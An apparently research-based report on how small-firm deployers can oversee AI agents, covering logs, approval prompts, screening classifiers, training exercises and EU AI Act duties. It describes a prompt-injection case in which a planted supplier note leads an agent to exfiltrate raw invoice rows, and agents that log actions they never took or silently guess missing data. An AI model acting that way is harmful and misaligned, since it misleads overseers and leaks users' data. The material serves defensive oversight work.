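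The instructors with only visual signs noticed 83% of the changes, while those in the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. For one kind of event, the vibration also cut response time from about five seconds to about two.

Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, adds that touch helped most when pilots were busiest, and did not make them worse at their other tasks. The vibration came on the inner or outer wrist to indicate the kind of change, and pilots confused the two in only seven of 168 cases. But each group had only about seven instructors, and they sometimes missed a vibration while using that arm to work the controls.

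When an agent stops asking before deletions, it could alert the office manager with a distinctive sound or a phone buzz. This is an inference from pilots, since the studies of agent interfaces described below did not try it. A buzz for every corrected postcode would soon be useless, so the builder would have to choose which changes trigger one. Sarter cites research on interruptions in which people who had to respond immediately did so, but made more mistakes in the work they had interrupted. People who could choose when to respond worked more accurately but risked responding too late. On that evidence, an agent should interrupt a phone call for a deletion and save its questions about postcodes for later.

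### Why a full log is not enough

Many agents offer a complete record of their steps, which seems to satisfy anyone who wants to know what the agent is doing. But the 7,230-word log that Magentic-One produced for its question about presidents' birthplaces would take about half an hour to read. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, report that the answer at the end of it was wrong. A question about a baseball player's 1977 season took 71 messages and 6,368 words, and that answer was wrong too. (The researchers had picked two questions that the system consistently failed.)

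Even a patient reader of a log would not get the information the three aims require. A log lists past events, so it does not show what the agent will do next. It also displays a change of permissions no more prominently than a web page loading.

The entries can also be false. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise three agents, and the most common error was that an agent listed one action but had carried out another. In one travel booking, the agent listed a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. A useful record therefore has to come from the software that carries out the actions.

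Logs also tend to omit what the agent failed to find. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed.

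The researchers then built a clearer display. It listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements of the task, with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross beside each requirement. Users could click on an item to see the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong, using this display for some and the ordinary log for others.

People who caught an error did so faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds compared with 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with 37 of 48 judgements correct (77%) compared with 35 (73%). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

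The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers filled in the display from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the user saw a tick. The study was small, but it is a reason not to judge an interface by how clear it feels to use.

### Plan previews

A plan preview serves the third aim, which is to show what the agent will do next. The agent lists its intended steps before it starts, and the user can change them. This takes little effort, and people seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject far more plans than single actions.

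A preview doesn't show decisions that come up only after work begins. The aquarium's website had a question about whether visitors lived in Washington State, and Magentic-UI proceeded as if they did not. No participant had thought to mention residency, and only two noticed the assumption. A preview also needs updating when the plan changes, and several participants wanted to see exactly what had changed from the plan they had approved.

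A sensible plan can make people less critical of the result. In another of their studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps towards it looked reasonable. Participants did worst with a flowchart, the display that focused most on the process, and spotted only 39% of wrong answers. Those using a checklist of requirements and assumptions spotted 65%. But the displays came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

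### One request, written twice

Suppose the hire firm's agent has finished comparing customer records and wants to remove the duplicates. Many agents would show the office manager the command they are about to run:

```
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE id IN (SELECT duplicate_id FROM merge_list);
```

She can probably guess that this deletes customers, but she cannot see how many, because the number depends on "merge_list", a list the agent made 20 minutes ago. If that list is wrong, she cannot tell from the request.

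The same request could describe its effects instead:

> This action would permanently delete 312 customer records that the agent marked as duplicates.
>
> 14 of these customers have hires booked for next month. 41 were matched only by surname, because both addresses are blank.
>
> Your instruction was "never delete a customer".
>
> This program cannot undo the deletion. The newest backup is from Friday at 18:00.

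This version covers what will change, who is affected and whether anyone can reverse it. The office manager can stop at the second or third paragraph without knowing anything about databases.

Ordinary software could supply most of the details. To count the records, it would run the same selection without deleting anything, then look those customers up in the bookings table. It would quote the instruction directly and get the time of the last copy from the backup service. The sentence about blank addresses would be the hardest to produce, because the software would need a record of how the agent built its list.

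Somebody has to design such a preview for every kind of action. That is easy for an email, where the recipients and attachments are known, and much harder for a program the agent has just written. The records may also change between the preview and the deletion, so the software should check again before acting and ask for new approval if the effects have changed.

### Does approval by consequence work?

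The best evidence comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

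The researchers designed a prompt that quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and describes the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. The user can open the events behind that description. In the invoice case, the prompt shows that the attachment was built from raw rows and would go to the auditor, and the user decides whether that breaks the restriction.

They compared this prompt with three others. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each design, made 12 decisions each, and half of the requests broke the user's rules.

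| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

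Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same information by consequence seemed to help further, but the size of that effect is uncertain: the adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Organising by consequence made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

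The log worked fairly well here, but these jobs had at most 12 steps, while Magentic-One's log had 90 messages. People also knew to be suspicious, since half the requests were unsafe. An office manager might see one dangerous request in several hundred, and by the time it appears, she may have stopped reading even well-written prompts.

The better prompts also take longer. At these median times, 50 approvals would take about 28 minutes with the consequence prompt and 14 with the short description. A small firm might accept the extra time for deletions and payments, but probably not for every edit.

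### Choosing when to ask

Zhou and colleagues treat the number of prompts as a problem of saving time. They noticed that people who find an agent's finished work is wrong usually search from the beginning for the first error, explain the correction and wait while the agent redoes everything from that point.

Suppose an agent does a shopping job in eight steps of 20 seconds each, and each check takes the user 10 seconds. If the agent goes wrong at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent redoes seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. With an extra check after step 4, it redoes only three, which takes 60 seconds, so the 10-second check saves 80 seconds of repeated work. If the agent goes wrong at step 7, the extra check saves no repeated work and only shortens the search for the error.

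The researchers' model weights such outcomes by their probability. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, the chance that its first error comes at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. For each possible gap between checks, the model adds up the expected time for checking, searching, correcting and redoing. It then works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest total expected time.

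In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, checks at these points reduced the average time for a task by about 14%, or 36 seconds, compared with a single check at the end. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by about 5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the extra checks.

These results support asking early, while the agent's interpretation of the job is still quick to correct. The model is less useful for deciding when to ask about a deletion, because it measures only time. A mistake that takes 20 seconds to redo gets the same weight whether it affects a font or a customer's entire history. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions.

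A more serious problem is that the model assumes people notice an error whenever they check, and then treats everything up to that point as correct. In the researchers' own first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. If an office manager approved a bad merge at step 4, the model would wrongly treat steps 1 to 4 as correct.

### Cues about where to look

An agent could also show how reliable it is at each part of a job, so that the overseer knows where to spend her time. The profiles by task type that Gu proposed could appear on screen when the user makes a request. The software would first show how it has classified the task and let the user correct the classification. Gu warns that a high score could make people rely on an agent too much.

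Older research gives some reason for optimism. Sarter describes alarms that indicate whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. Under heavy workload, these were better than ordinary on-off alarms at helping operators decide when to interrupt other tasks. The hire firm's agent could similarly separate merges that match on name, address and phone number from those that match on surname alone, so the office manager would know which group to check first. Sorting merges by the evidence for each match is safer than sorting them by the agent's stated confidence.

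### Making the reviewer think first

Some designs deliberately slow the reviewer down. In the simplest one, people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that these steps can reduce overreliance on AI in decision-making.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several ways to reduce overreliance on agents. One is to let users choose whether to see the AI's suggestion. Another is to show users a question at a risky moment, such as what assumption their approval rests on. They also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, which gives builders a reason to leave these features out.

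Later work on agents has recommended these steps more than it has tested them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest them as a possible remedy for the false confidence their own display produced, but leave testing to future research. The office manager could judge ten difficult pairs of records before seeing the agent's answers, and any disagreement would be informative. Judging all 300 pairs this way would mean doing the whole job herself.

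### Screening and undo

Automatic screening takes most decisions away from the overseer. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code's auto mode has two stages. A quick first check errs towards blocking and stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check reviews the actions the first one blocked, which removes most of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way.

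Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor behind their prompt as an automatic barrier, with no person involved. Across 120 runs containing an attack, it reduced the number with an unsafe action from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless jobs. Both agents ran on small language models, so the figures for current products would differ.

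The monitor caught 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps when it had the user's rule to check against, but only 38% when it didn't. This matters for a deployer who types only "clean up the customer list", because screening can enforce "never delete a customer" only if somebody has written that rule down or the builder has included a similar one by default.

Being able to undo an agent's actions helps when a mistake isn't caught in time. Epperson and colleagues built a tool that saves the state of a team of agents before each message, so a developer can return to an earlier point, change a message and let the work continue from there. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files in a project folder without screening, partly because programmers can review the changes in version control.

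A customer database may have nothing like version control. If the records of a father and son were wrongly merged, restoring Friday's backup would separate them, but it would also erase every booking made since Friday. If the office manager doesn't discover the merge for six months, the backup will be almost useless for fixing it. It would be better for the program to keep both original records, hide one and let her separate them at any time. Even then, the program couldn't recall an email that a customer has already read.

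### Inform the overseer, or make the mistake harmless?

Most of these designs are meant to help a person notice a mistake. Others limit the damage even if nobody notices at the time. The two kinds require very different things of the hire firm.

| Design | What people at the firm must do | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of consequences | Read and understand every request | Anything approved by mistake |
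| Login that cannot delete | Set it up once | Wrong edits and merges |
| Cautious default setting | Leave it alone | Harm the builder did not foresee |
| Backup the agent cannot reach | Set it up, test it and notice the loss | Sent emails, or damage found too late |

Designs that make mistakes harmless probably protect an unskilled deployer from lasting damage better than approval prompts do. Even with the best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved about a quarter of unsafe requests. A login that cannot delete data prevents the deletion even when the office manager would have approved it. A cautious default is better still for an owner who has never heard of database permissions, because the builder makes the choice. No study has directly compared these designs among inexperienced deployers, so this is a judgement based on how the designs work.

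The interface studies also had few participants like the office manager. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied technology employees, and only seven of the 48 people in Zhou and colleagues' main study had never used an agent. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made the finished work easier to review. A newcomer supervising a long job may benefit less from these displays.

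Technical limits cannot prevent every mistake, though. In the invoice example, the agent needed permission to email the auditor, so restricting its login would not have kept the raw rows private. The hire firm's agent needs permission to edit customer records in order to merge them. Once the firm has ruled out deletion, its most likely loss is a wrong merge, which somebody has to recognise.

The office manager is good at that if the screen shows customer records instead of commands. Passi and Singh suggest that an expert on a high-stakes task may need detailed records of the agent's actions, while a novice may need automatic alerts and simple summaries. A useful summary for her would show the two customer records side by side, with the reason for the match.

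### Will people just click through?

One objection to this friction is that people will remove it. Anthropic reports that many Claude Code users had, for convenience, set broad rules that approved whole classes of commands in advance. The company now suspends the riskiest of those rules when auto mode starts. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that the agent was not using the official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway.

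People may object to pointless interruptions more than to interruptions in general. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 77% of participants disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work. But the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and six of the seven tasks contained an error, so there was nearly always something to find. The same people might find the checks disruptive after a month of finding nothing.

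Passi and Singh accept that reviewing every action would destroy much of an agent's value, so they argue for adding friction at the few points where a person can still change the outcome. Combined with automatic screening, this could leave the office manager with two or three requests a day, each about something she understands. This answers the objection reasonably, but nobody has tested it over months of ordinary office work.

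The objection is weaker against technical limits, because they have no prompt to click through. But people can also remove them. If the agent keeps stopping with the message "permission denied", the owner may lose patience and give it their own login. A builder could make that less tempting by having the agent finish what it is allowed to do and leave the 312 suspected duplicates in a list for the office manager to review.

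## What kind of training improves oversight?

A login that cannot delete records does not prevent wrong merges, but the hire firm could train its office manager to recognise them. It could explain how the agent works, teach her a procedure for checking it, let her see it fail in a safe setting, or have her practise stopping it and repairing the damage. Most courses mix these approaches, but experiments that come close to testing them separately have had quite different results. None of these experiments trained people to oversee an agent working on an organisation's own records, so applying their results to the office manager is an inference.

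### Explaining how the system works

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends correcting faulty mental models with explanations suited to what users already know. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanation makes people better at catching an AI's mistakes, and found the opposite of what they expected.

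Researchers recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants and asked each to write a cover letter within 20 minutes. When a participant pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had deliberately put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

Half the participants had first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that covered the same material and also explained that a language model generates the suggestions, software filters them, and the text already in the letter influences later suggestions. The short video was meant to give participants a functional mental model of the assistant, and the long one a structural model.

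The long video improved viewers' scores on questions about the assistant's inner workings, but their letters contained more errors per word, as counted by Grammarly. The difference was two thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67). If error rates in both groups were normally distributed, a random letter from the long-video group would have a higher error rate than a random letter from the other group about 68% of the time.

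The researchers planned this comparison in advance, but they had predicted fewer errors after the long video. They reported a one-sided test, an odd choice for a result that contradicts their prediction, though a two-sided test on the same figures would also be significant at the usual 5% level.

The other results are weaker. To find out where the extra errors came from, Rismani and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis, without correcting for multiple comparisons, and found that viewers of the long video had accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The share of accepted suggestions that were faulty was also higher, but not significantly. Viewers of the long video rated the assistant as easier to use, but this difference was not significant after correction. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in how highly the researchers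 rated their letters for relevance, flow and tone.

Differences in language background, rather than the videos, may also explain the results. Two thirds of the people who watched the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who watched the long one. The researchers found no significant effect of this difference on the acceptance of faulty suggestions, but they don't report checking whether it affected errors in the finished letters. In their pilot study of eight people, the result went the other way, with 11% of the suggestions accepted after the long video being faulty, compared with 22% after the short one.

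Grammar errors in a letter are weak evidence about agents. The assistant wrote nothing until someone pressed a key, and every mistake was visible. Participants generally noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes, so some may have cared more about a good phrase than about spelling. An office manager overseeing an agent, by contrast, has to find a rare mistake among hundreds of correct changes, and a wrong merge does more harm than a misspelled word. The long video also explained how the assistant produced suggestions but not where it would go wrong.

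Rismani and colleagues suggest, but did not demonstrate, that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent and so led people to trust it too much. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which AI-literate users overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. That finding is consistent with the suggestion but does not settle whether it is correct.

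The drivers who understood adaptive cruise control well responded faster when it reached its limits, so explaining how a system works can help. An explanation probably helps most when it tells people what to check. The office manager can act on "The agent's summary is newly written text, so open the records," but not on an account of how language models predict words.

### AI literacy courses

Short courses on AI often combine an explanation with a warning and some tips. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tried this with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. One group spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely. The other read only a general introduction. Everyone then solved eight mathematical puzzles with advice from ChatGPT,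 which was wrong on four of them.

Across the eight puzzles, pupils who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also rejected 37% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19%, and that difference was significant. With so few pupils, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce overreliance, one of them with a specific warning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data.

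Telling deployers to be generally distrustful may be no better. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images, and the advice declined in quality during the experiment. According to TRR 318, the German research centre where they work, urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. A warning does not improve oversight if it leads an office manager to reject merges at random.

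Longer courses don't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. The 44 doctors each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in its suggestions. NEJM Clinician reports that these doctors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given suggestions without errors.

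Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial does show that doctors with 20 hours of training, on top of a medical degree, were still vulnerable to plausible mistakes in their own field.

People who know the work are somewhat less likely to be misled by an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public used an AI to help them judge tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. When the AI gave its reasons in writing, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The office manager's knowledge of the customers should help her too, but an agent's fluent explanation could reduce that advantage.

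The most encouraging course included practice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. After an introduction to how language models work and fail, these pupils discussed faulty answers as a class. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

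Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of these vague prompts, compared with 67% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. Their final answers averaged 11.4 points out of 20, slightly better than the other group's 10.3.

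The workshop had not used science problems, so the habit carried over to a new subject. But the school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test, so the groups may have differed for other reasons. The pupils from the workshop were not significantly better at telling vague prompts from good ones. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop may instead have made pupils more likely to act when they noticed a problem. The same lesson would help an overseer who suspects a merge is bad but lets it through.

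The pupils' own ratings of their knowledge and attitudes did not predict how well they did. Another study, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), had people act as a language model in training. They scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a comparison group (55.2 compared with 51.4), but did not rate themselves significantly better at recognising when an AI was trying to persuade them. To find out whether a course has worked, an organisation should therefore count the mistakes people catch, since a questionnaire could show an improvement when oversight has not changed.

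### Teaching a procedure

A procedure is easier to learn than an explanation. The office manager could follow a rule such as "open ten merged records before approving the rest" on her first day, without knowing what a language model is. One pilot in Sarter and Woods's simulator study handled the abandoned take-off correctly by following a procedure without knowing the reason for it.

Organisations also teach procedures when they run out of time. Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that they didn't have enough time to teach new automation. One said, in the researchers' paraphrase, that airlines had to rely on "recipe training much more than anyone likes." A recipe gets a pilot through a familiar situation, but the managers wanted pilots to have more chances to explore how the automation worked and to use it in different situations.

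Competition between airlines made this harder. When a training department found a better way to teach, cost pressure usually led the airline to shorten the course instead of producing more skilled pilots. Woods and Sarter observed that people expected automation to reduce the need for human expertise, but it gave pilots new things to learn as their job shifted towards supervision and handling unusual situations. A small firm that buys an agent to save time has the same reason to keep training short.

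For the hire firm, a few recipes are probably still the best use of the first half hour. They should be about the firm's own records where possible, because the records change less than the software. "Compare the phone numbers in both original records" will still make sense after an update, but "press the second button to keep approvals on" may not. But a recipe covers only the mistakes its author thought of. If the office manager checks only for blank addresses, she may approve a merge that loses a customer's delivery note.

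### Letting people meet failures

The best evidence for any kind of training comes from a series of experiments in Berlin, in which people supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid warned them of faults, diagnosed the cause and recommended a repair. They could check its diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, but they also had other tasks.

For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students, later excluding one for not following instructions. The students first learned to find and repair faults by hand in a four-hour session. When they began practising with a diagnostic aid, the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and that they should check the system. The aid worked perfectly during this practice for half the students. For the others, it failed to report two of ten faults, and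 the experimenter afterwards told these students which faults they had detected.

Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| What the aid did | Students only told that it could fail | Students who had met failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a fault for the first time | 80% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked it |
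| Missed a fault for the second time | 22% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked it |
| Gave a false diagnosis | About three quarters followed it | About three quarters followed it |

The groups were tiny, so the 80% and 18% represent about eight people and two people. But the difference at the first missed fault is large, and it fits how the students behaved beforehand. While the aid reported nothing wrong, those who had experienced failures looked up information about 19 times a minute, compared with about 14 for the others.

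By the second missed fault, the difference had almost disappeared because the students who had only been warned had now experienced a failure too. They apparently learned from it what they had not learned from the warning. At the hire firm, the first real failure might involve the customer list, so it would be better for the office manager to experience her first failure in training.

The training did not help people catch false diagnoses. Both groups had learned with an aid whose diagnoses were always correct, and about three quarters of each group later accepted a wrong one. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, the aid gave false diagnoses during training. People checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. In both experiments, people who had seen the aid fail during training learned to distrust only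 the function that had failed.

If the same is true of agents, practising on wrong merges will teach the office manager to look for wrong merges, but it may do little to make her suspicious of a summary that reports work the agent never did. She would need to see each important kind of failure at least once.

A larger experiment from the same laboratory shows that seeing an aid fail once can make people much less likely to follow its later errors. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students work with a similar aid. For half of them, its first diagnosis was wrong. When the aid gave all the students a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, two of these 44 followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail (20.4%).

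Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. Four of the five seem to have looked without taking in what they saw. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) calls this "looking-but-not-seeing". An office manager who opens every merged record because her procedure requires it could make the same mistake, and someone reading a log of her clicks might conclude that she had checked everything.

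These results seem to conflict with the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. They are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some students still made mistakes after encountering failures. But a fall from 20.4% to 4.5% would be well worth having for a firm choosing a course.

Unlike many overseers, the students had also spent hours learning to diagnose faults themselves, and Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only those who passed a test. Experiencing a failure made them check more, and they knew what to look for. Seeing an agent's program fail would help an owner less if the owner could not read the program.

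### Practising intervention

Noticing a failure is of little use to someone who cannot stop it. The airline training manager thought the most important lesson for pilots was "when to click it off", but those pilots could then fly the aircraft by hand. The office manager similarly needs to know how to stop the agent, withdraw its access, restore the records and carry on without it.

Research on drivers shows why people might need to practise deciding when to override an automated system and when to leave it alone. Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, reports that some early drivers of cars with antilock brakes were surprised when the brakes activated and inadvertently stopped them from working. This caused crashes or made crashes worse.

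Miller proposed training drivers in a simulator. One group would meet only routine situations, and another would also meet emergencies such as ice, sudden obstacles and failures of the assistance system. After about a month, everyone would drive again, in familiar situations and in new ones that resembled them. The paper only proposes the study and reports no results. The design is useful because it would measure whether people act correctly, remember how to, and can apply the lesson to a situation they have not practised.

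For agents, the case for practising intervention rests on incidents and common sense. If Summer Yue had rehearsed on the test inbox, she might have found out weeks earlier that she could not stop her agent from her phone. A drill tests the firm's equipment as well as its staff, so it is worth the time even if the office manager learns nothing new.

### How long does it last?

Nobody knows how long training in overseeing agents lasts, because nobody has measured it. The other experiments mostly tested people within hours or days.

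Reichenbach and colleagues followed their students for about two hours. Trust fell sharply after the first wrong diagnosis and recovered slowly as the aid gave correct ones, but the extra checking lasted for the whole session. Students who had seen an early failure looked up 97% of the information they needed, compared with 92% for the others. People may therefore keep checking after they begin to trust the system again, at least for a couple of hours. Clerc and colleagues found effects after two days and did not test later.

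The evidence on whether training lasts for several weeks is less encouraging, since the limits that Beggiato and Krems's drivers had only read about faded from their mental models. People may remember a failure better if they have experienced it, but the Berlin experiments were too short to show this.

Help from an AI doesn't necessarily make people more skilled. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged claims with an AI that corrected their mistakes. They were much more accurate with its help, but their accuracy without it declined over the four weeks of the study. The study was about misinformation, and tiredness may explain some of the decline. Still, a firm that trains its staff with a program that highlights every suspicious merge should also test them with the highlighting turned off.

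Training can also become outdated when the agent is updated, because the agent may make new mistakes even if the office manager remembers what she was taught. Suppose she has learned that it confuses customers with blank addresses, and the builder then fixes that fault. She might keep checking for an error that no longer occurs, or assume the agent has become reliable because the error has stopped. No study has tested whether training still helps after such an update, but the Berlin results suggest it would help mainly with the kinds of failure that stayed the same.

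The same reasoning applies when deployers switch to a different agent. Comparing a merged record with the originals should work with any agent that merges records, but knowing that one product asks before it deletes is useless or even harmful with a product that doesn't ask. The pupils in Clerc and colleagues' study applied a habit to a new subject, which gives some hope that habits also carry over to new agents, but those pupils used chatbots that only answered questions.

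### A proposed exercise

The exercise proposed below takes its main features from these experiments, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It should take an afternoon, with a shorter session a month later.

1. **Prepare a copy.** The owner copies the customer database, disconnects the copy from email and every live account, and has the agent look for duplicates in it. The owner then picks 40 of its decisions, some to merge two records and some to leave them apart, and checks that all 40 are correct.
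2. **Plant eight errors.** The owner changes eight of the decisions by hand, with two errors of each of four kinds: a merge of two different people, a merge that loses a booking, a change nobody requested, and a statement in the agent's summary that doesn't match the record.
3. **Test.** The office manager reviews all 40 at her normal pace. She knows that some may be wrong, but not how many. She accepts or rejects each one and writes down her reason.
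4. **Give feedback.** The owner shows her each error she missed and where in the records she could have seen it.
5. **Test again.** She reviews 40 new decisions with eight new errors. Two of them are of a kind she has not met, such as an obvious duplicate that the agent left separate.
6. **Practise the repair.** She starts the agent on the copy, stops it partway through, withdraws its login and restores the records from a backup. The owner times her.

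Both rounds should mix sound and faulty work, as the doctors' trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* did by planting errors in three of its six cases. Otherwise someone could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The firm therefore needs two figures: the detection rate, which is the number of planted errors caught divided by the number planted, and the share of sound decisions rejected. These results are invented:

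| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 3 of 8 (38%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Of these, errors of the new kind | None planted | 0 of 2 |
| Sound decisions rejected | 2 of 32 (6%) | 5 of 32 (16%) |

In this example, the office manager caught every error of a familiar kind in the second test but missed both new ones, so she would need to practise on those as well. She had also become more suspicious in general, and at her new rate she would wrongly reject about 47 of 300 sound merges, up from about 19. The firm might accept that if each rejection takes a minute to check, but she could do better by learning which records to doubt.

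A one-afternoon test gives only a rough measurement. Someone who catches half of all errors on average would still catch six or more out of eight about 14% of the time, by luck. The score will probably also overstate her ability, because she knows she is taking a test and one decision in five is wrong. In ordinary work, she may see one error in several hundred decisions, when she is tired and distracted.

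The firm should repeat the test after a month, and again whenever the builder changes the model, the owner changes the permissions, or the firm switches to another agent. It should also decide in advance what it will do about a poor result. If the office manager still misses half of the wrong merges after two rounds of feedback, it is safer to let the agent only suggest merges, or to have the database keep both original records, than to send her on another course.

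An owner with little experience of agents can plant only the errors they can imagine, and the unfamiliar ones may matter most. Builders know far more about how their agents fail, so they could supply a practice database with errors already planted and update it with each new version of the agent.

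## Should oversight depend on deployers with little expertise at all?

A builder that supplied a practice database would still need the hire firm to practise on it. The owner bought the agent to save time, and the office manager already has a full job. It is reasonable to ask why a product on general sale needs a trained person to oversee it.

Some people would make deployers competent. Others would make builders responsible for ensuring that their products are safe in unskilled hands, or limit what anyone may deploy without qualified oversight. Existing law includes elements of all three approaches, and the choice among them affects who gets the blame when an agent fails.

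### The person who takes the blame

In a 2019 paper, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Passi and Singh apply the term to frontline workers whose employer puts them "in charge" of an agent, although the builder's defaults and the employer's priorities largely determine what it does.

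Suppose the office manager approves a request that shows only a database command, and the command deletes 312 customer records. The log shows her name and the time of her approval, but not that the owner chose the login, that the builder chose to display the command instead of its effects, or that she was on the phone. Anyone who starts from the log will conclude that she was careless.

The crumple zone idea can excuse too much. The owner had real control over the login, and an overseer who reads a clear warning and approves the deletion anyway deserves some of the blame. In a small firm, the employee who clicked may also be blamed for decisions the owner made. Making the builder pay for the damage would not stop the owner from blaming her.

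### What EU law asks

The EU's AI Act divides the work between the deployer and the builder, which it calls the provider. Four of its articles relate most directly to oversight.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Builders and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, in a softer form since 27 July 2026 |
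| 13, instructions | Builders of high-risk systems | Make the system understandable and supply clear instructions | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14, human oversight | Builders of high-risk systems | Enable overseers to understand, monitor and override the system | Same dates |
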